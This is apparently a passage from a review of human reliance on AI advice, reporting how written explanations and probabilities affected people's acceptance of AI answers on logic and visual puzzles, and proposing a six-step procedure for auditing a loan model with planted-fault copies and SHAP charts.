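| Visual puzzles, AI's probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
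| Logic questions, AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the logic questions, the AI's written explanations helped people accept more right answers and recover from more wrong ones, and accuracy rose well above the AI's 60%. Probabilities helped people recover from errors a little more often than the answer alone did, but people also rejected more right answers, and accuracy did not improve. On the visual puzzles, the differences between types of support could all be due to chance.

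A likely reason for the contrast is that people can check a verbal argument against a verbal question line by line, whereas they have to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. But the two studies also differed in the AI models, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were. The large effect on the logic questions needs to be replicated, because it was measured with 20 people per group and ten questions. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, which looks like a copying mistake.

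On the logic questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. If a system showed forcing functions only when the AI's confidence was low, as Ashktorab and colleagues recommend, it would skip many of the cases where people most needed them.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accuracy on the visual puzzles would have changed if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's top probability was well ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. All of that gain comes from less underreliance, as agreement with right AI answers would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%, while recovery from wrong ones would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The calculation reused the same people's answers, so the rule still needs a test on new ones.

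### An audit, step by step

A data scientist deciding whether a loan model is fit for use could combine several of these methods in sequence. The evidence for each step comes from other tasks, and the sequence as a whole is a proposal.

1. A colleague makes ten copies of the model, plants a fault in five of them and hands her all ten unlabelled, along with a copy trained on shuffled records. She reads their SHAP charts and says which copies she would reject. Tests of explanation tools support using controls, but the benefit to analysts is unproven.
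2. Before opening the real model's charts, she writes down which features should matter, in which direction, and what she would count as a fault. Answering first has reduced overreliance in some single decisions. Its effect on audits is unknown.
3. She chooses the applications to inspect in advance, including some that could prove her wrong. If she expects the model to penalise missed loan payments, she includes low-scoring applicants who never missed one. Experiments on how people test hypotheses support this step only indirectly.
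4. She changes one feature at a time and reruns the model, working through a fixed list that includes the postcode and other features with short bars. The maze experiments support quick, decisive checks. Practitioners who could explore freely with interactive tools did no better than those with static charts, which is why she needs a list.
5. Where a chart looks odd, she opens the records behind it. A spike at one age might turn out to be a filled-in value. The fact-checking experiment shows that people will read evidence placed in front of them, but not that they find faults in data this way.
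6. She writes a case for deploying the model and a case against, and gives both to whoever decides. The evidence for presenting both sides is weak.

The first step also gives her a rough estimate of her catch rate. If she rejects two of the five faulty copies, her true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85% (a 95% confidence interval). If she rejected eight out of 20, the range would still be 19% to 64%. The five sound copies matter just as much, because an analyst who rejected all ten copies would have a perfect catch rate even if she couldn't tell good models from bad. A bank could narrow these ranges by pooling results from many audits, provided the analysts worked in the same way and the planted faults resembled the real faults in its models.
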